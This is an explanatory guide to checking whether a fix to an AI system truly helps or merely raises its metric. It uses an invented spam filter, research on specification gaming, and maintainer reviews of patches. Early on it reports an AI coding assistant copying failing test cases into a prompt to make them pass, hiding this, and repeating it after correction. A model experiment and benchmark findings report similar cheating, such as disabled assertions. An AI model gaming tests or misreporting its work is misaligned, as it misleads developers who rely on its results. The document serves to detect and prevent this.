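# How to check that a fix to an AI system does more than pass its test

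## What can go wrong with a fix that passes its test

A fix to an AI system is any change meant to improve how the system behaves, such as a reworded prompt, further training, an edit to a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), or new code around the model. People usually judge a fix by a metric, which is a score such as the share of tests passed, a benchmark result, or a rating from a judge model (a language model that grades another system's output). A metric covers some of what users want, on some of the inputs the system will receive. A fix can therefore raise the metric and leave users worse off, and whoever approves it needs ways to detect this before users do.

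### A prompt that contained its own test

A developer was improving a small text classifier built on a language model, using a prompt that contained a few worked examples. Several test cases kept failing, so the developer asked an AI coding assistant to add new examples of the unusual kinds of text that the classifier was getting wrong. Many of the failing tests then passed, but the developer read the prompt and found that the assistant had pasted in the failing test cases themselves. When the developer told it to correct this, the assistant did the same thing again in a form that was harder to spot. It wrote new examples only after several sharper complaints. A classifier will very likely get a test case right if the answer is in its prompt, so passing that test shows almost nothing about how it handles other text.

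The developer then rebuilt the episode as an experiment with a spam filter. In the first chat message, the developer gave the assistant the filter's prompt, 20 test messages with their labels and a score of about 75%, and asked for about ten new and different examples. In the second, the developer complained that some of the examples looked identical to test cases and asked for replacements. The developer ran this conversation 20 times with each of four models.

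| Model | Runs that copied test messages | Copying runs that disclosed it | Copying runs that copied again after the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 of 20 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 of 20 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 of 20 | 2 of 11 | 1 of 11 |
| Qwen3-coder | 15 of 20 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

This experiment covers one task, uses a short chat instead of a real coding environment, and includes none of the newest models. Finding no copying in 20 runs doesn't rule it out, since a model that copied 14% of the time would still get that result about one time in twenty. Sonnet 5 copied nothing word for word but wrote some examples to the same template as the test messages. The developer did not run the altered prompts on fresh messages, so the counts measure how often copying happened but not how much it inflated the score.

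Every run included the complaint, even the 40 in which GPT-5 and Sonnet 5 had copied nothing, and neither model ever disputed it. An assistant's admission that it cheated is therefore weak evidence that it did, and a reviewer has to read the prompt to find out.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* calls behaviour of this sort, where the work looks done but is not, "apparent success seeking". It suggests that training in environments that reward the appearance of success could in principle produce the habit, which would then carry over into ordinary use.

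### Three failures behind one better score

Copying is the crude case, but a fix can also go wrong when it contains nothing improper. The following example, including its numbers, is invented to show how.

A company uses a language model with a prompt to filter spam from its staff's email. It tests the filter on 1,000 hand-labelled messages. The filter labels 820 of them correctly with the old prompt and 850 after somebody edits it. The 1,000 messages are visible tests, meaning that whoever makes the fix can see or run them while making it. The new prompt may have any of three problems and still score 850.

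The fix may harm an unstated goal, something the user wants from the system that is in neither the request nor the metric. Staff want less spam, but they care more about not losing a customer's order. The metric counts a lost order and a stray advertisement as one error each. Suppose the old prompt made 180 errors, letting through 140 pieces of spam and blocking 40 real messages, while the new prompt made 150, letting through 80 and blocking 70. The filter now stops 60 more pieces of spam but blocks 30 more real messages. If losing a real message is exactly twice as bad as seeing an advertisement, the two prompts are equally good (140 + 2 × 40 and 80 + 2 × 70 both make 220). If it is more than twice as bad, the old prompt is better.

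The new prompt may instead cause errors on inputs close to the ones it repaired. Suppose the old filter missed a fake parcel notice asking for a small customs payment, and the editor added such a notice to the prompt as an example of spam. The new filter catches the fake, but it also blocks the courier's genuine notice, which has nearly the same wording but asks for no money. The old filter let the genuine notice through. This notice is a similar input, meaning that it differs from a repaired case in a small, known way, so a reviewer also knows the right behaviour on it. It is also a regression, a case that the old version handled correctly and the new version does not. If none of the 1,000 test messages is a genuine parcel notice, this regression does not affect the score.

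The edit may also treat the wrong cause. Suppose that most of the missed spam was long, and that the mail program cuts every message off after 500 characters before passing it to the model. The link that gave the messages away as spam came after the cutoff, so the model never received it. An editor who looks only at the failures notices that they stop in mid-sentence, and adds a line to the prompt telling the model to treat messages that break off as spam. The model then classifies thirty more test messages correctly. But the program still cuts off long messages, so a long letter from a client now goes to the spam folder. The right fix was to raise the 500-character limit in the mail program, but now that the score has gone up, nobody has much reason to look for it.

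### The metric and the true goal

Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, explain the underlying problem without mathematics by distinguishing three specifications. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, the design specification is what the designer writes down to stand in for it, and the revealed specification is what the system does. In their example, a robot has to move a mug within a certain time without breaking the mug or anything else. The designer's formula may penalise slowness and reward keeping a distance from other objects, which only approximates what the designer wants. For the spam filter, the design specification is a count of correct labels, and only the ideal specification accounts for the customer's order.

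The same idea has a compact notation in Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. Let x be an input, such as an email, and y the system's output, such as the label "spam". Let π, the policy, stand for the whole system as a rule that turns inputs into outputs with certain probabilities, so that a new prompt makes a new policy. R(x, y) is the reward for what the user actually wants, and R̂(x, y) is the reward that the metric gives. Averaging each over the inputs that arrive and the outputs that the system produces gives three quantities:

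- J(π) = E[R(x, y)], the expected true reward
- Ĵ(π) = E[R̂(x, y)], the expected proxy reward ("J-hat")
- g(π) = Ĵ(π) − J(π), the gap between them

For the invented filter, R̂ is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, so the test's estimate of Ĵ is 0.82 for the old prompt and 0.85 for the new one. If losing a real message is three times as bad as letting spam through, R can be 1 for a correct label, 0 for missed spam and −2 for a lost message. With the error counts given above, J is (820 − 80) / 1,000 = 0.74 for the old prompt and (850 − 140) / 1,000 = 0.71 for the new one. The metric rose by 0.03 while the true reward fell by 0.03, so the gap between them grew from 0.08 to 0.14.

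Wahi treats this pattern, Ĵ up and J down, as the working sign that optimisation has gone too far, but the score can mislead even when J does not fall. In a production system that the same work describes, one change to a prompt raised a judge model's pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

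A gap alone does not prove gaming, though. Suppose that the scoring script has a bug and credits every prompt with 20 correct labels that it never checked. Every score is then 0.02 too high, and every prompt shows a gap. But the bug adds the same constant to all of them, so whichever prompt was better still scores better, and choosing by score leads to the same choice as before. In symbols, if R̂ = R + c for a fixed number c, then g = c for every policy and the ranking of outputs is untouched. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, build this into their definition: a reward is misspecified when it fails to preserve the order in which the true objective ranks outputs. (They write the gap the other way round, as true reward minus proxy, so its sign flips between the two works.)

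The change in the gap after a fix therefore deserves attention. Wahi suggests reporting it as g(π) − g(π₀), where π₀ is the old version, along with J and Ĵ separately. For the invented filter, the change is 0.06. A good fix can still widen the gap. If J had risen from 0.74 to 0.75 while Ĵ rose from 0.82 to 0.85, the gap would have grown, but users would still have been better off. Subtracting one reward from the other also makes sense only when both are on the same scale, which here meant deciding how much a lost message should count against the filter.

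J is an idealisation that nobody can measure directly, so people approximate it with expert review or with held-out tests, which check the same requirements but were not used to make or choose the fix. The score gap is the score on the visible tests minus the score on the held-out tests. It is easy to confuse with g but captures only part of it. For example, if the held-out tests also count a lost order as one error, the score gap can be zero while g is large.

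### Specification gaming and its neighbours

Specification gaming means satisfying the letter of a task or metric while defeating its purpose. When the metric is a reward being optimised, this is usually called reward hacking. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm raised that face by turning the block upside down, and collected the reward without stacking anything.

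Gaming a test has been compared to a student copying homework, and an assistant that pasted test cases into a prompt did nearly the same thing. NIST, the US standards agency, found such behaviour in evaluations of AI agents and sorts it into two categories. They are solution contamination, where a model finds information that reveals the answer, such as an online walkthrough, and grader gaming, where a model exploits a gap in the grading. On coding benchmarks, models looked up newer versions of the code, disabled assertions (lines that stop a program when something is wrong) and added logic specific to the tests.

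A fix can overfit even when the metric has no loophole. For example, someone tries forty wordings of the spam prompt and keeps the one that does best on the 1,000 messages. Part of its lead is real and part is luck with those messages, so it will probably do less well on a new thousand. The metric measured the right thing, but on too few messages for the number of wordings tried. More tests of the same kind would help here, though they would not have fixed the Lego block problem, which needed a different reward.

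An incomplete fix is even less worrying when the developer is open about its limits. Suppose a developer adds examples of parcel scams, the filter catches more of them, and the change note says that fake invoices still get through. The filter is better, but 150 errors remain. This is a problem only if somebody takes the score of 850 to mean that the spam problem is solved.

Goal misgeneralisation is harder to recognise, because the specification can be correct. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) describe it as what happens when a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They gave a language model called Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, where the model first had to ask for the values of two unknowns. It did well on new expressions with one or three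 unknowns. When there were no unknowns, it still asked questions such as "What's 6?" before answering. All ten examples were correct, but they were equally consistent with "ask for what you need" and "always ask something first". Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralisation among the synonyms and close relatives of reward hacking. When checking a fix, it is better to keep the two apart, because tightening the metric does not help if the metric was not at fault. It helps instead to test the system on an input where the intended goal and the wrong one lead to different behaviour.

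The borders between these problems are not sharp, and an odd-looking solution is not proof of gaming. Krakovna and colleagues compare the flipped block with Move 37, a surprising move by the Go program AlphaGo in its second game against Lee Sedol that turned out to be pivotal. They acknowledge that such solutions lie on a spectrum and that they have no objective way to tell the good ones from the bad.

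The harm does not depend on intent. An optimiser, meaning a procedure or agent that repeatedly proposes changes and keeps those that score best, can exploit a metric's weakness without representing it. Wahi points out that keeping the high scorers is enough. People also do this without meaning to. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues studied homework from an introductory programming course. Students could submit as often as they liked, but they saw only how many tests they had passed, not the tests themselves. Their finished programs still overfitted to the tests. A reviewer can therefore reject a fix without deciding whether an assistant "meant" to cheat.

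### Where the idea comes from

In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart argued that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it as a means of control. The familiar version, Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A similar problem appeared in automated program repair, where a tool generates many candidate patches for a bug and accepts one that passes the program's tests. GenProg, the best-known early tool, was reported to have fixed 55 of 105 defects. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined the patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. They called a patch "plausible" if it gave correct outputs on all the tests, and checked separately whether it was correct. For 37 of the 55 defects, no reported patch was even plausible,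 because some of the tests had checked only that the program exited without an error code. GenProg had produced correct patches for 2 defects. Of its 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to deleting functionality, and across the tools in the study such patches had removed features that users wanted and introduced new security holes. The researchers then built a tool, Kali, that could only delete functionality, and it found correct patches for 3 defects.

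In the same year Smith and colleagues borrowed the word "overfitting" from machine learning for patches that pass the tests used in the repair but fail independent ones. They ran GenProg on hundreds of buggy student programs, each with two separately written test suites, using one suite for the repair and the other to judge it. The median patch passed all of the first suite and 75% of the second. The instructor's versions of the programs were a couple of dozen lines at most, which made thorough second suites possible but makes the 75% figure a poor guide to large software. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a reward, had been collecting their own anecdotes, and by 2020 the list behind Krakovna and colleagues' article held around 60 examples. The two lines of work have since come closer together. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez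 and Franch, 2026) records that many of the leading repair tools are now agents built on language models. Such an agent can handle everything from reading the bug report to validating its own patch.

### The order of the checks

A reviewer does best to start with the work that a good score would bias.

1. Write down the unstated goals before looking at the result, and give each one a guardrail measure. This is a quantity that the fix need not improve but must not worsen beyond a limit set in advance. For the spam filter, the obvious one is the number of real messages lost.
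2. Find out whether the fix addresses the real cause. Ablation is the main tool: remove or disable one part and see whether the result depends on it.
3. Score the fix on held-out tests and work out the score gap.
4. Test similar inputs, such as the genuine parcel notice beside the fake one.
5. Compare the old and new versions case by case to find regressions, which a total like 850 hides.
6. Read the change itself and the record of how it came about. Reading is how the developer caught the copied test cases.

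If an optimiser chose the prompt or the output by repeated scoring, the reviewer also has to ask how many candidates it tried and what it could learn from the scores. If the fix retrained a model or edited its weights, the reviewer has no readable text to inspect, and the change may affect unrelated tasks. The decision to release comes after all of these checks, and somebody has to keep monitoring the live filter because spammers change what they send.

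## Writing down what the metric leaves out

As the first check, before anybody edits the spam filter's prompt, a reviewer writes down what staff want from the filter besides correct labels, and how much of that they can lose to the fix. A reviewer who waits until the new prompt has scored 850 will find it harder to think of reasons to reject it, and is more likely to decide that a few lost bank alerts don't matter.

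### How often models meet unstated requirements

Writing requirements down would matter less if models reliably met the ones people leave out. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models do this on three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each task had 20 requirements, such as warning travellers about the weather. Each prompt stated ten of its task's requirements and omitted the other ten, in rotation, so that every requirement was stated equally often. Scripts and a judge model then checked the outputs against all 20.

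In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement in at least 98% of its outputs. A case is one requirement under one combination of prompt and model. The share was highest for format requirements (70.7%) and lowest for conditional ones (22.9%), which apply only to some inputs. "Never block a genuine bank alert" is conditional, since most messages are not bank alerts.

The guesses were also fragile. Accuracy on a requirement varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt when the prompts didn't state it. When Yang and colleagues swapped one version of a model for another, 5.9% of unstated requirements lost more than 20% in accuracy, almost double the share for stated ones. One small update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim. A developer who had never written down that requirement would have had no test to detect the drop.

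Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, found similar trouble in newer models. They ran 16 models as agents on a simulated phone, with 205 requests that carried hidden requirements. In one, a user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so that they can each wear one and hear a podcast. The agent should also switch the sound to mono, so that each earbud carries the whole recording, and centre the left–right balance. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios. The researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed, so this rate doesn't apply to ordinary requests. GPT-5 passed 44.9% of the scenarios and its successor, GPT-5.1, only 20.5%, so a team that upgraded could have lost behaviour it didn't know it relied on.

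Models follow requirements less reliably when one prompt lists many of them. Yang and colleagues found that models followed a requirement 98.7% of the time when the prompt stated it alone, but with 19 requirements in one prompt the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for the smaller Llama 3.3. An automated search for the best subset of requirements to include raised Llama's average accuracy by 3.8% and cut the prompt's length by more than 40%. Newer models can probably follow longer lists, but the full list still belongs in the tests, and the prompt needs only the requirements that the model gets wrong without being told.

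### Where to find the goals

To find what the metric leaves out, the reviewer can start by reading a few hundred messages that the old filter handled and asking what staff would miss if it stopped. They would miss bank alerts, even though nobody praised the filter for delivering them. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, likens such requirements to the "must-be" features that customers never mention because they take them for granted. Logs help when they show what people did next. *MapSatisfyBench* (2026), a test for map assistants, used anonymised map-service logs to find needs that users had not stated but that affected their final choices. The old prompt and code are also worth reading because an odd line may be there for a reason that everyone has forgotten.

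A lack of complaints is weak evidence of approval, though, because staff may never have known that a blocked order had been sent. Copying everything the old filter did would also preserve its mistakes.

**Complaints and corrections.** When somebody drags a message out of the spam folder, the log records both an error and what the person wanted instead. Complaints show which errors annoy people most, but they are skewed towards errors that people can see. People are more likely to report an advertisement in the inbox than a blocked order, because few of them open the spam folder. Complaints also miss whatever the old system always got right, which a fix can break.

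Asking users directly fills some of these gaps, but an AI assistant may not do it well unprompted. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users, who left some requirements unsaid. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and no other model in more than 5%. The models asked 609 questions across the whole benchmark, of which only 24% were about something the user had left out and 53% were about something the user had already said. When agents did ask about a missing requirement on the information tasks, they went on to meet it in 10 of 33 cases (30%), against 61% when they worked from the original request. This was partly because of errors by the simulated users, 9% of whose answers contradicted the task.

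Interviews work better when they follow a fixed set of topics. *From Chat to Interview* (2026) compared OntoAgent, an interviewing agent that follows a structured guide, with models that simply chatted. On requirements about style, the chatting models had an elicitation score below 0.01, while OntoAgent reached 0.55. For the spam filter, the reviewer might ask each of the finance, sales and support teams which messages would do the most harm if lost, how quickly mail must arrive and what other software depends on the labels.

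**Reasons for rejecting work that passes.** If a reviewer has rejected earlier fixes despite good scores, the reasons show goals that the metric omits. Most of the research on this comes from software, and the next part of this section covers it.

The reviewer imagines that the new prompt labels all 1,000 test messages correctly but staff still want the old one back, and asks why. Each message might now take ten seconds to arrive. The filter might be blocking bank alerts, which were rare in the test set. Or the answers may have changed from "spam" to "This looks like spam", which the mail program can't read.

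It helps to work through a list of categories, such as the six in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026): factual errors and omissions, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security, bias, instability after updates, and deliberate misuse. A system can do well on one goal and badly on another. In tests by Endor Labs, a security company, GPT-6 Astra's code passed 82.1% of the time for function but 34.1% for security. Working through categories can find harms that have never happened, which the old system's logs and users' complaints cannot. But it depends on the imagination of whoever is doing it, and it turns up many harms that are too unlikely to test. Yang and colleagues had the same problem with requirements that a model had brainstormed, so they asked three people to pick out the important ones and kept any that at least one person chose.

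### Why maintainers reject code that passes its tests

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured how much a test score can leave out. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real bugs and feature requests from open-source projects, in which an automated grader checks whether a model's patch passes the project's tests. METR took 265 passing patches, written by five models for issues from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, and asked maintainers of those projects whether they would merge them.

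Maintainers can be strict, so METR also gave them human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and they accepted about 68% of these. METR then divided the models' results by this baseline, so a model whose patches were accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. The automated pass rate was on average 34.9 percentage points above the merge rate before this adjustment and 24.2 points above it afterward. Even with the adjustment, roughly half of the apparent successes did not count as mergeable.

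The maintainers' main reasons fell into three groups. Some patches didn't solve the reported problem, some solved it but broke other code, and some worked but were of poor quality, for example because they didn't follow the project's standards. More thorough tests could in principle have caught patches in the first two groups, but even thorough tests can miss poor quality, because a program can behave perfectly and still be harder to change.

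*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) gives an example from its benchmark, which grades whether maintainers would merge a patch. The task was to send all of a program's warnings through one new helper function. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the helper and wrote the rest directly to the error stream. The user sees the same text either way, but if somebody later changes the helper to write to a log file, only the first line of each of these warnings will go there. The maintainer had classed this fault as a "blocker", serious enough to stop a merge.

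METR's study is limited because the models could not respond to a maintainer's comments, as a human contributor would, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. More recent models still have the problem to some degree. Ruby on Rails (2026) tested whether models use a function that the web framework already provides. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote its own replacement in 8 of 63 runs and Claude Opus 5 in 14. The project notes that such code may pass the checks but "isn't the Rails way".

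The 68% matters as much as the gap to someone listing goals. If maintainers reject about a third of the patches their own projects once accepted, a single reviewer's objection may be a matter of taste. An objection is a stronger candidate for the list if several reviewers raise it or a reviewer can tie it to a specific harm.

### A commission for the spam filter

A loose list of wishes is easy to misread, so a fixed form helps. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which coding agents must create or improve another agent to meet a written commission, like one a customer might send. Every commission has four parts: the goal, the interface, the constraints and the resources. Here is an invented commission for the spam filter.

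- **Goal:** Keep spam out of staff inboxes without losing or delaying mail that they need. A lost order or bank alert is worse than a stray advertisement. Sorting newsletters is not part of the job, and neither is raising the score by copying test messages into the prompt.
- **Interface:** The filter receives one message and returns exactly "spam" or "not spam".
- **Constraints:** The editor may change the prompt but must ask before changing the mail program.
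- **Resources:** The editor has the present model, the 1,000 labelled messages and a month of logs.

The goal lists some things that the fix is *not* for. One of AgentSWE's commissions similarly rules out hard-coding the sample cases. The constraint is worded as "ask before" because an outright ban could rule out the right fix, such as raising the mail program's 500-character limit in the earlier example.

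Coding agents may not meet a goal even when it is stated clearly. In AgentSWE's creation tasks, the agents could practise on two sample cases, and the benchmark then scored their work on six others that tested more of the written requirement. Eleven attempts finished with at least 90 out of 100 on the samples but averaged 9.9 on the other cases. One of the models tested, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also attempted ten tasks to add features to existing software. In eight, feedback during development identified a requirement that the model was violating, but the finished work still violated it. *TestJack* suggests one reason why a coding agent might recognise a requirement and skip it: rewards based on tests give no credit for behaviour that the tests don't check. Each important goal therefore needs its own measure.

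### Turning a goal into a limit

A guardrail measure needs a set of cases, something to count in those cases, and a limit. Here are three requirements from the commission written as guardrail measures, again with invented numbers.

| Goal | What to measure | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Staff receive their bank alerts | Genuine alerts blocked, on a separate set of 1,500 | At most 2 in 1,000 |
| Mail arrives promptly | Response time, old prompt against new, on the same messages | No rise |
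| The mail program can read the answer | Answers other than "spam" or "not spam" | None |

The fix goes forward only if the metric improves and every guardrail holds. Let M be the metric, let G₁, …, Gₖ be the guardrail measures, with lower values better, and let L₁, …, Lₖ be their limits. The fix must satisfy M(new) > M(old) and Gᵢ(new) ≤ Lᵢ for every i. With a single weighted score, by contrast, a large enough gain in M can make up for any amount of harm. Lu and colleagues apply the same principle in FrontierCode, where a patch that fails any blocker scores zero however good the rest is. Less serious faults are "non-blockers", which only lower the score. A reviewer can likewise reserve hard limits for harms that no improvement would excuse.

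The limit on lost bank alerts should depend on how much harm a lost alert does. If the company receives 500 alerts a month, a rate of 2 in 1,000 means losing about one a month, and the finance team can say whether that is acceptable. The reviewer should also measure the old filter's rate, because if it already exceeds the limit, a fix could lose fewer alerts and still be rejected.

The ordinary test set can't check this limit. If only six of its 1,000 messages are bank alerts, a prompt that blocks one in ten alerts will still let all six through about half the time. With 1,500 alerts, the limit allows three to be blocked, but a prompt whose true rate is 4 in 1,000, twice the limit, would still pass about 15% of the time. The reviewer could require that none of the 1,500 be blocked. A prompt with a true rate of 2 in 1,000 would then pass only about 5% of the time (0.998¹⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), but a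 good prompt that blocks only 1 in 1,000 would fail 78% of the time. Collecting more alerts reduces both kinds of mistake. If that isn't possible, the team has to decide beforehand which mistake it would rather make.

A filter can also meet this limit by accepting every message that claims to come from a bank, so the reviewer should count the fake bank alerts that get through as well. One AgentSWE task similarly requires software both to resume legitimate work after a crash and to reject out-of-date instructions, so a program that refuses everything fails.

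Adding examples to a prompt makes it longer and can slow the model's responses. Response times vary from run to run, so a requirement that they not rise needs a margin. The reviewer can time the old prompt five times on the same messages and require the new one to be no slower than the slowest of those runs. This check is worth applying to the slowest 5% of messages as well as to the median, because a few very slow responses hardly change the median.

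**Output format.** A script can check every answer exactly, so the limit can be zero. The script must be as strict as the mail program. If the test counts "Spam." as correct but the mail program accepts only "spam", the score could stay at 850 while the filter stops working.

Some limits apply to the change itself rather than its results. FrontierCode's maintainers can restrict which files a patch touches and how many lines it changes. A cap on added length would similarly limit changes to a prompt.

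More guardrails are not always better. If each has an independent 5% chance of failing a harmless fix, ten of them will stop about 40% of harmless fixes (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). Reviewers who see that many false alarms will start to approve fixes that fail.

### The objection that no list is complete

Even a careful reviewer's list will miss something. Some goals don't exist until people see an alternative. *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark of how agents work with users, gives the example of a shopper who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates in running shoes, and who wants them once the agent mentions a shoe that has one. No interview beforehand could have revealed this goal. People never mention other goals because they seem too obvious, and different teams may want opposite things. A list can even do harm if the person approving the fix assumes that nothing else has changed because the fix stayed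 within every listed limit.

The list is still worth writing, even though these points count against treating it as proof of safety. Lost bank alerts, slow mail and unreadable answers are all foreseeable, and each is easy to test once somebody has written it down. How much a written list helps in practice is less certain. Yang and colleagues recommend a continuing process of finding, testing and monitoring requirements, but they did not try it with working developers.

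To find harms that nobody foresaw, the reviewer needs to compare how the old and new versions behave without deciding in advance what to look for. When this comparison or a later complaint reveals a new harm, the reviewer can add it to the list and set a limit that the next fix must also meet.

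## Testing whether the fix addresses the real cause

The second check is whether the fix works for the reason its author believes. In the earlier example of spam cut off after 500 characters, telling the model to distrust messages that break off improved the score, but raising the limit might have improved it just as much. The score therefore can't show which edit addresses the real cause, but an experiment can, because the explanations behind the two edits predict different results on other messages.

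### The procedure

Here are the steps for the truncation example.

1. **Measure how often the failure occurs without any fix.** A language model usually samples its output, meaning that it picks each word partly at random, so the same message can be "spam" in one run and "not spam" in the next. The reviewer runs each missed message through the old filter ten times.
2. **State the supposed cause as a claim that could be false.** "The filter is weak on long spam" fits almost any result. "The filter misses this spam because the link comes after character 500" is false if the filter also misses the same messages with the link moved to the top.
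3. **Derive a prediction about cases nobody has looked at yet.** If breaking off is a mark of spam, genuine messages should seldom break off. If the mail program truncates everything, every genuine letter over 500 characters will break off too. A few minutes with the logs would settle it.
4. **Change only that cause.** The reviewer raises the limit and leaves the prompt alone. If somebody rewrites the prompt on the same afternoon, nobody can tell which change helped.
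5. **Run a control edit.** This is an edit of similar size and form that lacks the part that is supposed to work. Here the reviewer could raise the limit but delete the links from the messages. If the filter now catches the spam anyway, the model needed more text but not the link, and the claim in step 2 was wrong.
6. **Undo the fix.** The reviewer sets the limit back to 500 and checks that the failure returns. If it doesn't, something else has changed, such as the version of the model.

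The change in step 4 can be very narrow. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, describe an experiment in which Chen and colleagues took a wrong claim from a model's own reasoning and presented it, unchanged byte for byte, as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. Changing only the apparent source raised the model's rate of explicit correction by 23 to 93 percentage points.

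### Why one successful rerun proves little

People choose which cases to fix by looking at what failed, and some of those failures happened by chance. Suppose a filter has a 70% chance of getting each of 100 difficult messages right. It will miss about 30 in any one test. If an editor then adds a useless line to the prompt and reruns those 30, the filter will get about 21 right.

Using the same random seed (the number that starts the sequence of random choices) before and after the fix may not be enough to isolate the fix's effect. Fan, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* that when they ran the same model twice with the same seed, the two answers began alike and then diverged. They concluded that comparing one answer from before an edit with one from after doesn't show what the edit caused.

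Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) designed a replay method for this problem in *Guessing Without Momentum*. They studied a compressed version of the model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. They took a recorded play, restored the board and the model's conversation to a chosen point, and let the model continue ten times with a proposed fix and ten times without it. Every continuation from that point had the same budget of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), and running out counted as failure. They wrote down the outcomes, thresholds and decision rules before each round.

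When the model resumed from four points in failed plays without any fix, it completed the level in 19 of 40 continuations. The original plays had each used between 82,000 and 127,000 tokens on the level and lost, which might have suggested that the model couldn't complete it. A useless fix tried once from one of these points would have appeared to work about half the time.

The researchers tested a fix that gave the model a cue, a short message about a colour that had appeared on the board and vanished between the images shown to the model. In the game VC33, a bar turned orange after the fourth of seven clicks and grey after the fifth. The model left the orange state out of its measurements and lost the level. From that point, 9 of 20 continuations succeeded without the cue and 17 of 20 with it, over two rounds. At three points in other games, 14 of 30 continuations succeeded with the cue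 and 14 of 30 without it, even though the model mentioned the colour in 29 of the continuations with the cue and only 9 of those without it. The model received the information, but lacking it probably wasn't what held the model back in those games. The success in VC33 is also weaker evidence than a success somewhere new would be, because the researchers found the problem there and built the cue for it.

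Another game, LS20, shows why a reviewer should predict the intermediate behaviour as well as the final result. The model completed the game in 16 of 20 continuations with a different cue, about an animation it had seen earlier, and in 12 of 20 without it. The researchers had expected the cue to make the model visit a certain coloured tile before trying the goal, but the model did so in 8 of 20 continuations with the cue and 8 of 20 without it. The four extra completions therefore don't support the diagnosis. The cue may have helped in some other way, or the difference may have been luck.

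### How many runs are enough

In the invented example, the old filter labels one long spam message correctly in 3 of 10 runs, and the filter with the raised limit does so in 8 of 10. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the fix made no difference.

There were 11 correct runs out of 20. If the fix did nothing, those 11 could have been any of the 20 runs, and there are 167,960 ways to choose 11 runs from 20. The number of ways in which eight or more of them fall on the fixed filter is

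C(10,8) × C(10,3) + C(10,9) × C(10,2) + C(10,10) × C(10,1) = 5,400 + 450 + 10 = 5,860,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Dividing by 167,960 gives about 0.035. A two-sided test also counts the equally uneven splits in which the fixed filter does worse, so the p-value is about 0.07.

A useless fix would produce a gap as large as the one between 30% and 80%, in either direction, about one time in fourteen (p ≈ 0.07), so the result is encouraging but not enough for an important decision. With 20 runs on each side and the same percentages (6 and 16 correct), p falls to about 0.004. The reviewer has to choose the number of runs beforehand, because somebody who keeps adding runs until p drops below 0.05 will eventually confirm many fixes that do nothing. To support a claim about long spam in general, the reviewer also needs to test many different long messages, because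 all of these runs use the same one.

Repeated runs are usually practical. Twenty continuations in the ARC-AGI-3 experiment took 20 to 35 minutes on one graphics processor, and producing a spam label takes far less computation than playing a game.

For an agent that acts over many steps, the reviewer also has to restore everything that affects the run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with snapshots from 24 points in a simulated environment where tools sometimes failed at random. They used a fixed policy instead of a model to choose the actions, so a perfect replay would have matched the original run. The replay diverged at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The snapshots left out the position in the stream of random numbers, so the tools failed at different moments in the replay.

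Five copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed with one another, so comparing only the copies would have missed the fault. It appeared when the researchers compared the copies with the original run. Saving the random position removed the divergence. The final grades were the same in every condition, so the fault would not have changed pass counts in this environment.

### What a control edit has to match

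A fix can help or harm for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis. Adding text to a prompt, for example, leaves less room for everything else. When Aioanei and colleagues added computed summaries of the game to every turn, the model completed 43, 42 and 41 levels in three runs, compared with 45 in each of two runs without them. The summaries may have displaced some of the model's own history. A control edit of the same length would help separate the effect of extra text from the effect of what the text says.

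The same researchers made a comparison of this kind at points where the model had misread evidence it already had. They sampled its next reply to three versions of the request: unchanged, with five sentences of advice to check its work, and with a computed note stating the fact it had missed. In one game, the note helped but the advice did not. With the unchanged request, the next move matched that of a successful play in 8 of 16 replies in one batch and 7 of 16 in another. It matched in 3 of 16 replies with the advice and 15 of 16 with the note.

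Even so, a better next move did not lead to better games. In 975 whole games, the mean score was 19.19 with a broader package that included such notes and 18.84 without it, a difference of about half its standard error. A reviewer should therefore measure the result users care about as well as the step the fix was meant to correct.

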